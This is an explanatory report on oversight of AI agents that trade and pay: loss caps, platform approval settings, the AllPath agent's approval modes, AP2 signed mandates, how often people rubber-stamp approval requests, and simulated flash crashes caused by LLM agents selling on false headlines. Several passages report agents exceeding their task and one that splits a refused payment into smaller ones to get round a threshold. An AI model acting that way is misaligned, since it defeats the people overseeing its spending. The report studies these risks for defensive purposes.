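A broker can demand more collateral or close a position as losses grow, but the price may jump while the market is closed. Wang and Saxena give the example of a human-run fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options in 2018. After prices spiked 18 per cent, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

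### Why approval does not cap the loss

Requiring approval lets a customer stop an order, but it doesn't limit the loss on an uncovered option, which depends on how the price moves afterwards. In the example, the approval screen might show $200 of income for the uncovered sale and $100 for the protected version, so a customer with little experience of options could easily prefer the more dangerous order. Even a careful reviewer who rejected nine out of ten such orders would still approve one in ten, each with no maximum loss.

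The brokers Interactive Brokers and TradeStation offer two of the systems that require approval for every order. The agents in these systems can propose any trade that the customer's account permits, which may include uncovered options.

A cap on the number of contracts has the same weakness, because the potential loss on a single uncovered call has no upper limit. Ten of the 22 systems that place orders enforce some limit outside the model, but the researchers count mandatory human approval as a limit, so fewer than ten may have a numerical cap.

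The most useful check is to calculate the worst possible loss before placing the order. For a simple option position, software can calculate this exactly and reject the order if the loss is too large or unlimited. Only 4 of the 22 systems enforce such a check. The software also has to check each part of a combined order separately, because the agent's sale could go through before the purchase meant to limit its losses.

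Brokers can also forbid uncovered sales. Alpaca does this for all customers, which limits the damage from the 136 GitHub projects that name Alpaca, whatever their own code allows. Even so, an agent that sells a put option with a set price of $100 may still have to buy 100 shares for $10,000, and could lose nearly all of that if the company failed.

One entry in the programming competition was unusually cautious, in that fixed rules approved each trade first and the AI model could only reject it. The project enforced eight safeguards outside the model, while no interface from a broker or exchange enforced more than three. The project had no stars on GitHub and traded only with simulated money.

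None of the 26 systems verified the sources of the text they read or compared market data with an independent feed. This makes a loss limit even more important, because it still works when an order is based on false information.

### Controls on five retail platforms

The comparison site Finder reviewed five companies' disclosures in an August 2026 article carried by Boston 25 News. The table combines Finder's findings with later information about Robinhood.

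| Product | Money the agent can trade with | Approval and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, agents built in its app | A separate account | Approval of each trade, on by default |
| Robinhood, outside agents | A separate account | Order previews, with an approval setting not yet available to everyone |
| Public Agents | The customer's Public account | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
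| SoFi Composer | Not stated | Customer sets the trading rules and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | A separate sub-account | Customer sets limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | Not stated | Customer approves every action |
| Webull | The main account | Customer must verify orders and monitor positions |

Coinbase for Agents comes closest to providing the caps that Lobstar Wilde lacked, because customers can limit both the size of a trade and the total money available. These limits help only if customers choose sensible values. Public's approval process differs from Robinhood's because a Public customer approves an agent once and does not review its later trades.

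A separate account limits the customer's loss to the money in it, provided that the agent cannot borrow or make uncovered sales. It does less to protect the customer's privacy. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that an outside agent can trade only in its own account but can read the balances, positions and order histories of all the customer's accounts.

Webull's code contains limits on the value and quantity of orders, but Wang and Saxena found that its checks for options orders never use them. Knight Capital's account limit was also not connected to order entry. Wang and Saxena also found that Public's interface for outside agents accepts uncovered option sales without a confirmation step. That interface is separate from the Public Agents product in the table.

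### Robinhood's changing limits

At first, Robinhood let agents place orders only for long positions in shares, according to its *Trading with your agent* page in June 2026, so they could not bet on a fall in share prices. Finder reported that by autumn agents could also trade options and crypto, and about 200,000 customers had opened accounts for them. Total trading had passed $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per account.

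Sources disagree about which options orders agents can place. Finder says that agents cannot combine several options in one order, while Wang and Saxena found that the order tool supports some combinations with limited losses. They also found that one of Robinhood's support pages allowed only purchases of options, while the tool's documentation allowed certain covered sales. Neither allowed uncovered sales. An agent that only buys options can lose what it paid for them, but one that sells a put may have to buy falling shares, as in the Alpaca example.

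Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that approvals are on by default for agents that customers build in its app. Finder reports that Robinhood was still rolling out the setting to customers who use outside agents. An agent can trade without confirmation if the customer tells it to act without asking.

Customers also receive a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that its support staff could compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. That comparison may help settle a dispute, but it happens after the trade.

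Disconnecting an agent may also leave some orders in place. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing the in-app agent before its release, warned that disabling the agent would not cancel orders already submitted. It also said that automated tasks could run as often as once a minute. An agent placing a $200 order every minute would commit $4,000 while a customer looked away for 20 minutes. The public terms may differ, but a customer who wants to stop an agent should also check for open orders.

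### Who pays for an agent's mistake

All five companies place the risk of bad trades on the customer. Robinhood tells customers, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and says it does not control, supervise or audit the third-party agents they connect. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions, according to the Boston 25 News article. Coinbase Advisor is a registered investment adviser with a duty to act in its clients' interests, but its terms make customers responsible for their own trading.

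The Securities Investor Protection Corporation protects customers when a US broker fails. It can replace up to $500,000 of missing assets per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade the customer never intended.

Knight and Citigroup lost their own money when their limits failed, so they had a strong reason to fix those limits. Under the retail terms, most of the cost falls on customers, who usually cannot inspect the platform's code. A Webull customer would have been unlikely to discover that the options checks ignored the order limits.

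## Approval designs for AI agents that trade and pay

Most of the options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena scored let an AI model place orders without a mandatory human step. In contrast, AllPath, a trading agent, sends some orders to a person and lets others through after checks in code. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign limits in advance so an agent can pay within them while the user is away. Both designs depend on people reading what they approve, and recent evidence from coding agents suggests that people often approve without reading.

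### Who checks what in AllPath

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026. It trades US shares and options at real market prices with simulated money. Code, a language model and a person each check different things.

| Checker | What it checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether a trading rule's condition is met, whether an order is within the caps, and whether a change to a rule is valid | Cannot judge whether a trade is sensible |
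| Language model | The day's trades and the agent's own rules, every night | Cannot place or approve orders |
| Person | Orders that need confirmation, and whether a strategy still makes sense | May take hours to answer |

The caps limit the value of each order and the number of trades a day. The value cap never blocks the sale of an option, because that could trap the owner in a losing position. Orders to buy options never go to a person for approval, but the agent cannot make uncovered sales.

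### One order through the gates

The project's sample rule file contains a plan for holding shares in the chip company Nvidia. One rule buys $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205. Another sells all the shares if the price falls below $170. The software ignores the file until a person activates it. Suppose someone activates it, and the price then falls to $204.

1. Code that checks prices every 15 to 60 minutes finds that the buying rule's condition is met. No language model takes part in this test.
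2. More code compares the order with the caps. If the cap on each order were $5,000, the order would stop here.
3. The file requires confirmation, so the software puts the order in a queue and notifies the operator. The rule cannot trigger again until a person resets it.
4. The approval screen shows the price that triggered the order, the current price, the difference between them, and the approximate number of shares, which is 39 in this case.
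5. The operator approves or rejects the order, for example through a link that works once and expires after 24 hours. The software sends an approved order to the broker.

The screen shows both prices because the market moves while the order waits. In the project's demonstration data, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 has triggered an order, but the price has since risen to $164.15. An operator who approves the order without checking the current price would buy at a price the rule no longer allows. Code could catch this by rechecking the condition at approval.

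A delay matters more for the rule that sells below $170. Under the settings that Zhang describes, this sale would apparently also wait for approval, because the whole file requires confirmation. If the price fell from $170 to $160 during the wait, the delay would cost about $390 on 39 shares. The operator could instead let the rule execute automatically within the caps, but the sale could still come up to an hour late because the software checks prices only at intervals.

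The agent's own notes record approval delays of about 20 to 120 minutes. On 21 September, a sale meant to take place above $1,050 a share went through at $1,038.

### The human-approved and autonomous modes

AllPath's two modes applied to changes that the agent proposed to its own trading rules after its nightly review. In the first mode, the operator had to approve each change. In the second, a change took effect as soon as it passed the checks in code. The agent placed orders the same way in both modes.

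| | Human-approved, 11–27 August | Autonomous, 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Changes applied | 4 | 56 |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Time until a decision or automatic change | Median of 8.8 hours, up to 80.7 | About 2 minutes |

The code checks that a proposal is based on the latest version of the file and changes only the strategy's reasoning and rules, so the agent cannot give itself permission to trade without approval. The code does not check whether a new rule is wise.

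Both of the operator's rejections came from disagreements about the market. After chip shares had risen, the agent proposed buying closer to the current price, but the operator expected prices to fall back. The rejections show that a person can add a different judgement, but Zhang does not report the account's returns, so it is unclear whether that judgement was better.

In the autonomous period, the agent added 19 rules, which people reviewed only after they had taken effect. The operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. A circuit breaker would have restored human approval if the account had lost more than a set share of its value, but losses never reached that level.

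The nightly review found one serious error. A rule file capped each holding at 12, meaning 12 per cent of the portfolio, but the software expected the decimal 0.12. No holding can exceed 1.0, or 100 per cent, so the limit could never take effect. The model detected the mismatch and proposed a correction, which the operator approved.

### Faults with nothing to approve

Some of the most serious faults involved no request that a person could have rejected. All four live strategies had draft status for several days, so the software was not watching them and their stop-losses were inactive, although the screens displayed the strategies normally. In another case, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded five orders that did not exist and used up the rules that had triggered them. The operator found that error by reading the trading journal.

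An approval step covers only the actions that an agent proposes, so it cannot catch a sale that should have happened but didn't. To catch missed sales, AllPath needs to display what it is monitoring and compare its records with the broker's. Its screens now mark every strategy that the software is not monitoring.

The evidence on human approval of orders is very limited. Only 12 share orders passed through the queue, and the operator approved 11. The operator was also the paper's first author, the money was simulated, and the test lasted seven and a half weeks. The two modes ran one after the other in different market conditions, and Zhang does not claim either was safer.

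### Signing a purchase

AP2 records approval in signed documents that other companies can check, rather than in the agent's conversation with the user. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed a document and that nobody has altered it since.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two signed documents, called mandates, for each purchase. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate authorizes the payment.

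Take the purchase of a pair of trainers for $199, a sample from the documentation, with the user present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model.
3. The user checks the purchase on that screen and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs both mandates.
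4. The user's wallet, or another company that holds the card details, checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant checks that the signed checkout matches its own record, and its payment processor takes the money.

If the merchant raised the price to $219 after the user had signed, the records would no longer match and the purchase would fail.

A user who will be away signs limits on what the agent may buy instead of signing a finished purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the limits allow one pair of a specific model of trainers in a particular size, from one merchant, for at most $200 within an hour. The agent later finds the trainers for $199, signs the finished purchase with its own key and attaches the user's signed limits. Code at the merchant and the payment companies checks the purchase against the limits, and the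 purchase fails if it breaks any of them. A merchant that is unsure whether an order meets the limits can ask the user to return and confirm it.

### What the signature proves

The signatures prove that someone with the right key approved these limits and that the completed purchase fits them. In a dispute, the merchant and the card issuer can use the same records to show what each side agreed to.

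What a signed approval proves depends on whose key was used. In one version of AP2, the user approves with a credential issued by an outside party, such as a bank. In another, the company that supplies the agent signs on the user's behalf. The company's signature proves only that its system recorded the user's consent, so merchants have to trust the company.

Neither version proves that the agent understood the request. Suppose a British user asks for size 9 trainers and the agent drafts a mandate for a US size 9. If the user confirms without noticing, every signature will be valid even though the shoes are the wrong size. To prevent this, AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding back to a user who plans to be away, but this helps only if the user reads it.

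The better of the two arguments for signing in AP2's documentation is that signed limits restrict the damage when the agent chooses badly. The documentation also presents signed proof of intent as its answer to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but this claims too much because the model drafts the document that the user signs. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that any language model could be an attacker.

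A signature also cannot show that a risk signal is true. Suppose a company uses a similar mandate to let an agent move up to $1 million to a named account if the company's bank appears to be failing. If the agent acts on a false headline, the payment still passes because the recipient, amount and date all fit the mandate. AP2's standard limits cover details such as goods, recipients, amounts and dates, but not the reason for paying. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as requiring signed confirmation from a second source.

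Repeated purchases are another weak point. The $200 limit applies to each purchase, so an agent that used the same mandate ten times could spend $1,990. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing such a mandate unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. But if an attacker controls the model, this rule works only if separate code guards the agent's signing key. Payment companies may also reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to.

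A limit can also go wrong because of its units. AllPath's documentation defines the maximum price of a purchase in whole cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, and its sample budget of 1,000.00 appears to be in dollars. If one company wrote a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the limit would grow a hundredfold.

### The card networks' version

Mastercard developed a related system with Google. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, it links the user's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record. If the user is present, the record confirms that they approved the basket. If the user is absent, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

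The two systems are compatible, but AP2 specifies the sequence of checks before the money moves, while Verifiable Intent focuses on a record that the consumer, merchant and card issuer can all consult. This record has the same weakness as AP2's mandate, since it preserves misunderstood instructions as well as correct ones.

When an agent makes repeated purchases, a signed document can state a monthly budget of $1,000, but it cannot show how much the agent has already spent elsewhere. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has therefore proposed a shared service that records what the user authorized and keeps that record up to date. Its draft framework was open for comment until 30 September 2026.

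None of these systems has a long record in use. Mao and colleagues found that AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. Google has since released a version that allows purchases while the user is absent, which The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes as a pre-release. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, now oversees both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. Their shared leadership makes a common standard more likely.

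### How often people simply approve

The best recent figures come from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if 3 per cent of requests were harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that most requests were probably routine. It also had a reason to emphasize the weakness of human review, since it was explaining why it had made automated review the default.

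The developer blog Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

A reviewer this weak makes waiting worthwhile in fewer cases. In the earlier example of a mistaken $500,000 sale, waiting was worthwhile unless the delay in a real emergency cost more than about $4.5 million. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of false alarms instead of 90 per cent, that threshold drops to about $685,000.

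Hyrax also says that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans more carefully than single requests. That may be right, but users can also reject a safe plan because they want a different result. A company could test the idea by asking staff to approve a day's planned payments together.

Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. Of their 140 rules, 26 settled a decision in advance and 114 told the agent to ask. The agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and the participants had approved 133 of them. These participants saw fewer requests for such actions than people using the study's other designs but approved a larger share. The comparison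 is imperfect because they saw requests only for actions that their rules had left open.

The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do, with some cases involving both problems. Because the sample contains only reports of damage, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

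A payment request should be easier to judge than a computer command because it can show the recipient and amount in plain words. People may also take more care with money. But the Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about money with one click, and AllPath's 12 orders are far too few to show whether people review payments better than commands.

### Four places to put approval

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day for a company, worth $290,000 in total. It makes 800 payments of $50, 150 of $400, 45 of $2,000 and 5 of $20,000. The company could involve a person in four ways.

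| When a person is involved | Payments the person sees each day | If nobody responds | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 1,000 | No money leaves | Errors that a tired reviewer misses |
| Payments above $500 | 50 | Large payments wait | Many small payments |
| Unusual payments | About 22 | Flagged payments wait | Fraud that looks routine |
| Payments above $500, which go ahead after four hours unless cancelled | 50 | The money leaves | Anything nobody checks in time |

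The figure of 22 flagged payments a day is based on the assumptions that two payments a day are wrong and that software flags 90 per cent of wrong payments and 2 per cent of sound ones. About 20 of the 22 would then be sound, so the reviewer could learn to approve them all.

### What a threshold lets through

A higher threshold saves a lot of time but lets more money leave without review. The table assumes that each review takes two minutes.

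| Approval needed above | Payments reviewed | Time needed | Normal spending without review | Most that 1,000 payments could send without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | 33 hours | $0 | $0 |
| $100 | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| $500 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $5,000 | 5 | 10 minutes | $190,000 | $5 million |

With a $500 approval threshold, a person reviews only 5 per cent of the payments but about two-thirds of the money. A faulty or manipulated agent could still send 1,000 payments of $500 each without approval, for a total of $500,000, well above the company's normal daily spending. If nothing limited the number of payments and the agent made one every second, this would take less than 17 minutes.

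With a daily budget for payments that don't need approval, an agent can send much less money without review. Suppose payments of $500 or less don't need approval and normally total $100,000 a day. A budget of $120,000 leaves some room for busy days, and once the agent has spent it, every further payment needs approval. This lowers the most the agent can send without review from $500,000 to $120,000 and doesn't add to the reviewer's normal workload. If the company released the budget at $5,000 an hour and someone checked a summary every two hours, the agent could send about $10,000 between checks.

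AP2 can express these limits as a one-day mandate with a maximum of $500 per payment and a total budget of $120,000. Somebody still has to track the spending accurately, which EMVCo's shared service would do.

An agent can also get around a threshold without any attacker. If it needs to pay $900 and a person refuses, it may make two payments of $450 to finish its task. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar behaviour in an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals. The company's software should therefore add up payments to the same recipient and, after a refusal, block that recipient until a person lifts the block.

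The same study suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when an action is hard to reverse. A fixed dollar threshold doesn't account for this. A $400 transfer to a new crypto address may deserve more attention than a $2,000 card payment to a regular supplier, because the company can dispute the card payment.

### Delays with a right to cancel

A delay protects the company only if someone reviews the pending action before the delay ends. AllPath's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the six proposed rule changes. With a four-hour delay, at least three would have taken effect before he decided, unless the deadline had made him answer sooner. A delay that counts only working hours would avoid the worst case, in which a payment goes out on a Saturday night while nobody is watching.

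AP2 lets a user set a future date for a payment and advises agent developers to let users manage their active mandates, but neither measure guarantees a right to cancel a pending payment. To guarantee that right, the bank, wallet or smart contract that holds the money has to enforce the delay and accept a cancellation from the user without the agent's help.

How long an agent should wait for human approval depends on how much money the delay could cost. Early loan repayments and most invoices can wait four hours at almost no cost. A rule to sell Nvidia below $170 cannot wait that long, because the price may keep falling in the meantime.

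## Simulated markets of AI agents reacting to false headlines

A cap or an approval step limits what one agent can do, but not the combined effect of hundreds of agents that read the same headline and sell the same share, each within its own cap. Regulators have not published the records that would show how much of the 2013 fall came from software reading the false AP tweet, so researchers have turned to simulated markets. Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* contains the most detailed simulation. They first measured how three language models respond to a false headline, then placed hundreds of agents that behave the same way in one market.

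### How three models traded one position

The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each received market snapshots showing recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and had to answer buy, sell or hold. The snapshots covered three stocks, nine price changes over the previous five minutes, and two positions, one just bought and one showing a 3 per cent loss. Half of them also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered all 108 snapshots three times, for 324 decisions per model.

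When the headline was present, Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases and the other two models in 100 per cent. They nearly always sold the whole holding. Without it, the models behaved quite differently:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek sold in eight of nine cases when the price had fallen 6 per cent and the position was already losing money.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

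Selling shares on news of an accounting investigation makes some sense, because the news could lower the share price if it were true. But the news report named no source, and the models could have kept their shares. The test gave them no way to look for confirmation, which some real agents have.

Changing the headline or the prompt made little difference. The researchers replaced the investigation with a cut in the company's forecasts or the resignation of its chief executive, and also tried a prompt in which analysts and a risk manager advised the trader. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of headline and prompt, and Luna in at least 20. With the new prompt and no headline, each model sold in only four or five cases.

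### Replaying four real hoaxes

Wang and Saxena also gave the models four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. One was a forged press release about the technology company Emulex, which cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The others were a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly, and the AP tweet.

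| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with "the President" in place of Barack Obama's name | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the AP and Pentagon reports, and 307 of those answers called for confirmation. It was not as cautious about the Emulex release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement.

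Gemini sold in 28 per cent of decisions when the AP tweet named Obama, and in 96 per cent when another name replaced his. Most of the answers that did not recommend selling mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. The incident was probably in the model's training data, although the name of a former president may also have shown that the news was out of date. A new hoax would contain neither clue, so a firm that tests its agent only on famous hoaxes could greatly overestimate how well the agent resists false news.

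### How the simulated market works

The simulated market trades one share for an hour. The share is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake. The price changes every second:

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Price impact starts at $0.0004 per share, so selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. The impact can rise fivefold when prices are volatile, because buyers tend to withdraw then, as they did in 2010. Value traders, who know the share is worth $100, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that.

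These figures allow a rough check on the results. If selling is steady, the price stops falling once value traders buy as fast as others sell. The total price drop, in dollars, is then the number of shares sold per second divided by 80.

| Seller | Shares sold | Time | Fall by this formula | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Larger program, modelled on 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% |
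| 400 DeepSeek agents after the false headline | About 112,000 | 4 minutes | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The formula works for the two programs but underestimates the effect of the agents. The agents' orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares at irregular times, and each block moves the price more once the market is volatile.

Each agent holds 300 shares for one investor and decides every 240 seconds, though not all at the same moment. The researchers chose that interval because TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading program, took more than 240 seconds to decide even in its fastest configuration. The agents buy and sell as often as the models did in the decision test. The headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents. The researchers ran each setting 50 times.

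### From a few sellers to a crash

Wang and Saxena count any price fall to at least 5 per cent below the true value as a flash crash. The table shows how often the false headline caused one among DeepSeek agents. The rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of DeepSeek's.

| Agents | Shares they hold | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
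| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |
| 400 | 120,000 | 100% |

Two hundred agents hold half as many shares as the selling program that lowered the price by 2.6 per cent, but they cause a larger fall because they sell everything within about four minutes.

In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed near $100 for about four minutes after the headline, fell to about $91 as the agents' orders arrived, and recovered within minutes. With 400 agents in the market, investors ended on average 5.2 per cent worse off than if they had held their shares, or $1,560 on a $30,000 position. An attacker who had bet on a fall could profit without controlling any agent.

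Agents can also turn an ordinary decline into a crash without any false news. The selling program alone never moved the price far enough to count as a crash. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, it caused a crash in 94 per cent of runs because the agents began selling once their positions showed a loss. The larger program alone lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. The fall grew to 13.8 per cent with 200 DeepSeek agents, 17.3 per cent with 400 and 23.7 per cent with 800. Luna agents did not deepen the fall because they never sold on price alone.

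Gemini's agents added less to the fall, and their results are much less certain. The researchers estimated each model's behaviour from only nine answers per market state. When they resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. For 400 DeepSeek agents in the larger crash, the fall ranged only from 15.8 to 18.1 per cent.

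### What each control achieved

The researchers tested three controls, all of which work outside the language model:

- **Corroboration:** an agent acts on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
- **Automatic freeze:** the agents' new orders stop for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within 60 seconds. The threshold is three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices normally vary in a minute.
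- **Hard limits:** no agent may hold more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost 3 per cent of a full position must stop trading.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Selling program | Crash modelled on 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
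| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration appears to block the false headline perfectly because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. In April 2025, however, a second news organization repeated the false tariff report. When Wang and Saxena let the false headline get past the checks of half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs. This is close to the rate with 200 unprotected agents, so a check that stops half the sales can still be inadequate. Corroboration also does not stop sales triggered by falling prices.

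The hard limits worked well against falling prices but less well against the headline, because agents sold before they had lost anything. The market still crashed in about 6 per cent of headline runs. The 3 per cent threshold also suits DeepSeek, which, when reacting to price alone, sold mainly positions that were already down by that much. A model that sold after a 1 per cent loss could do much of its damage before the limit applied.

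Only the automatic freeze worked well on its own in all three situations. It works without checking whether the news is true, and it responds within seconds of the first sharp fall, before most agents have decided what to do. But every agent in the test had it. If only half of the 400 agents had it, the 200 without it would probably be enough to crash the market in about nine runs out of ten. The owners of the frozen agents would still benefit, because their agents would not sell near the bottom.

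### Why halting worked and selling did not

A stop-loss, which sells automatically when the price falls by a set amount, can protect one investor, but it made the simulated crashes much worse. When agents sold after a 3 per cent loss instead of halting, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half.

Each sale pushed the price towards the level at which other agents had to sell. If all 400 agents sold their 300 shares at once, the normal price impact would lower a $100 share price by $48, and the impact is larger when prices are volatile. The automatic freeze could not stop these sales because the researchers let stop-loss orders bypass it. With the freeze switched on, the crash modelled on 2010 still became a collapse in all 150 runs. Such a complete collapse is less likely among real investors, because they buy at different prices and their stop-losses would not all trigger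 together.

Halting may leave an agent holding shares that really are losing value. Wang and Saxena tested this case by cutting the true value by 8 per cent. Without controls, the 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

That result supports halting after a single piece of bad news, but it does not cover a company whose value keeps falling. If the company fails, an investor whose agent halted after a 3 per cent loss could lose nearly all of the remaining value. Someone therefore needs to be able to review the position after a halt and sell it gradually if the danger is real.

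### Why the exchange pause did not start

The false headline never triggered a simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the US system that pauses trading in a share after a sharp price move. The lower limit was 5 per cent below the average price of the previous five minutes, so it fell as the agents' sales pulled that average down.

If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so the share loses 8 per cent without touching the limit. In the simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2 per cent with the exchange system in place, only slightly less than the 9.6 per cent without it.

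The real system might do somewhat better, because its reference price moves in steps and lags further behind a falling price. In this example, the price would reach the real limit at about $94 after three minutes, and trading might pause.

The simulated pause did start during the crash modelled on 2010, when selling was much faster. It occurred twice per run and reduced the deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent. The agents' own freeze and hard limits limited the fall to 9.2 per cent.

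### Why faster models made the fall worse

When 400 simulated DeepSeek agents all made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 per cent. A faster model could still help one investor sell before the worst of a crash.

The same 120,000 shares could now reach the market in one minute instead of four, which is 2,000 shares a second instead of 500. By the earlier formula, value traders buy 500 shares a second when the price is about $6 below value, but they buy 2,000 a second only when it is $25 below. The lower price then causes more agents to sell at their next decision, which also comes sooner.

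The simulation speeds up the sellers but not the value traders. If buyers also used faster models, the fall might be smaller. With the freeze and hard limits in place, the fall stayed at 9.2 per cent even with faster decisions.

### The cost of false halts

The automatic freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In the simulated market, random noise moves the price with a standard deviation of less than 8 cents over a minute. If the threshold is based on that noise, a fall of about 23 cents triggers a freeze. Two agents selling 300 shares each in a calm market lower the price by 24 cents, which is enough to trigger it.

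The table shows how often this happened in an hour without any shock. The last column assumes that each freeze lasts its full ten minutes and that none overlap.

| Agents | Threshold, in standard deviations | Halts per hour | Minutes without new orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 DeepSeek | 3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 400 DeepSeek | 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 400 Gemini | 3 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 400 Gemini | 5 | 1.5 | 15 |

Gemini's agents had more halts because they traded more. The higher threshold reduced the halts and still gave good protection. With the hard limits also in place, no shock was more than 1.5 percentage points deeper than in a market without agents.

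With both controls on, Gemini's agents traded 4.1 per cent of their holdings in a calm hour, down from 9.8 per cent, mainly because every agent already held the limit of 300 shares and could not buy more. When the researchers raised the limit to 600, trading returned to 9.8 per cent and the depth of the crashes barely changed.

Real markets would probably produce more false halts, because large price moves are more common in them than in this model's random noise. A sensitive threshold could also let someone freeze other investors' agents by selling a few hundred shares of a thinly traded company. A ten-minute wait matters little to an investor who trades once a day, but it would matter much more to an agent that had to buy shares quickly to close a losing bet.

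### How much depends on the assumptions

Wang and Saxena changed one feature of the market at a time. The table gives the main results for DeepSeek agents. Most of these checks used 30 runs instead of 50, so the first rate is 93 per cent rather than 92.

| Setting | Headline crashes with 200 agents | Headline crashes with 400 agents | Fall from the larger selling program, without agents and with 400 |
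|---|---|---|---|
| Original market | 93% | 100% | 9.2%, 17.3% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4%, 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6%, 8.6% |
| Price impact doesn't rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 9.2%, 13.4% |
| Investors hold different numbers of shares | 100% | 100% | 9.2%, 18.1% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 9.2%, 12.8% |
| Agents decide at intervals of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2%, 13.3% |

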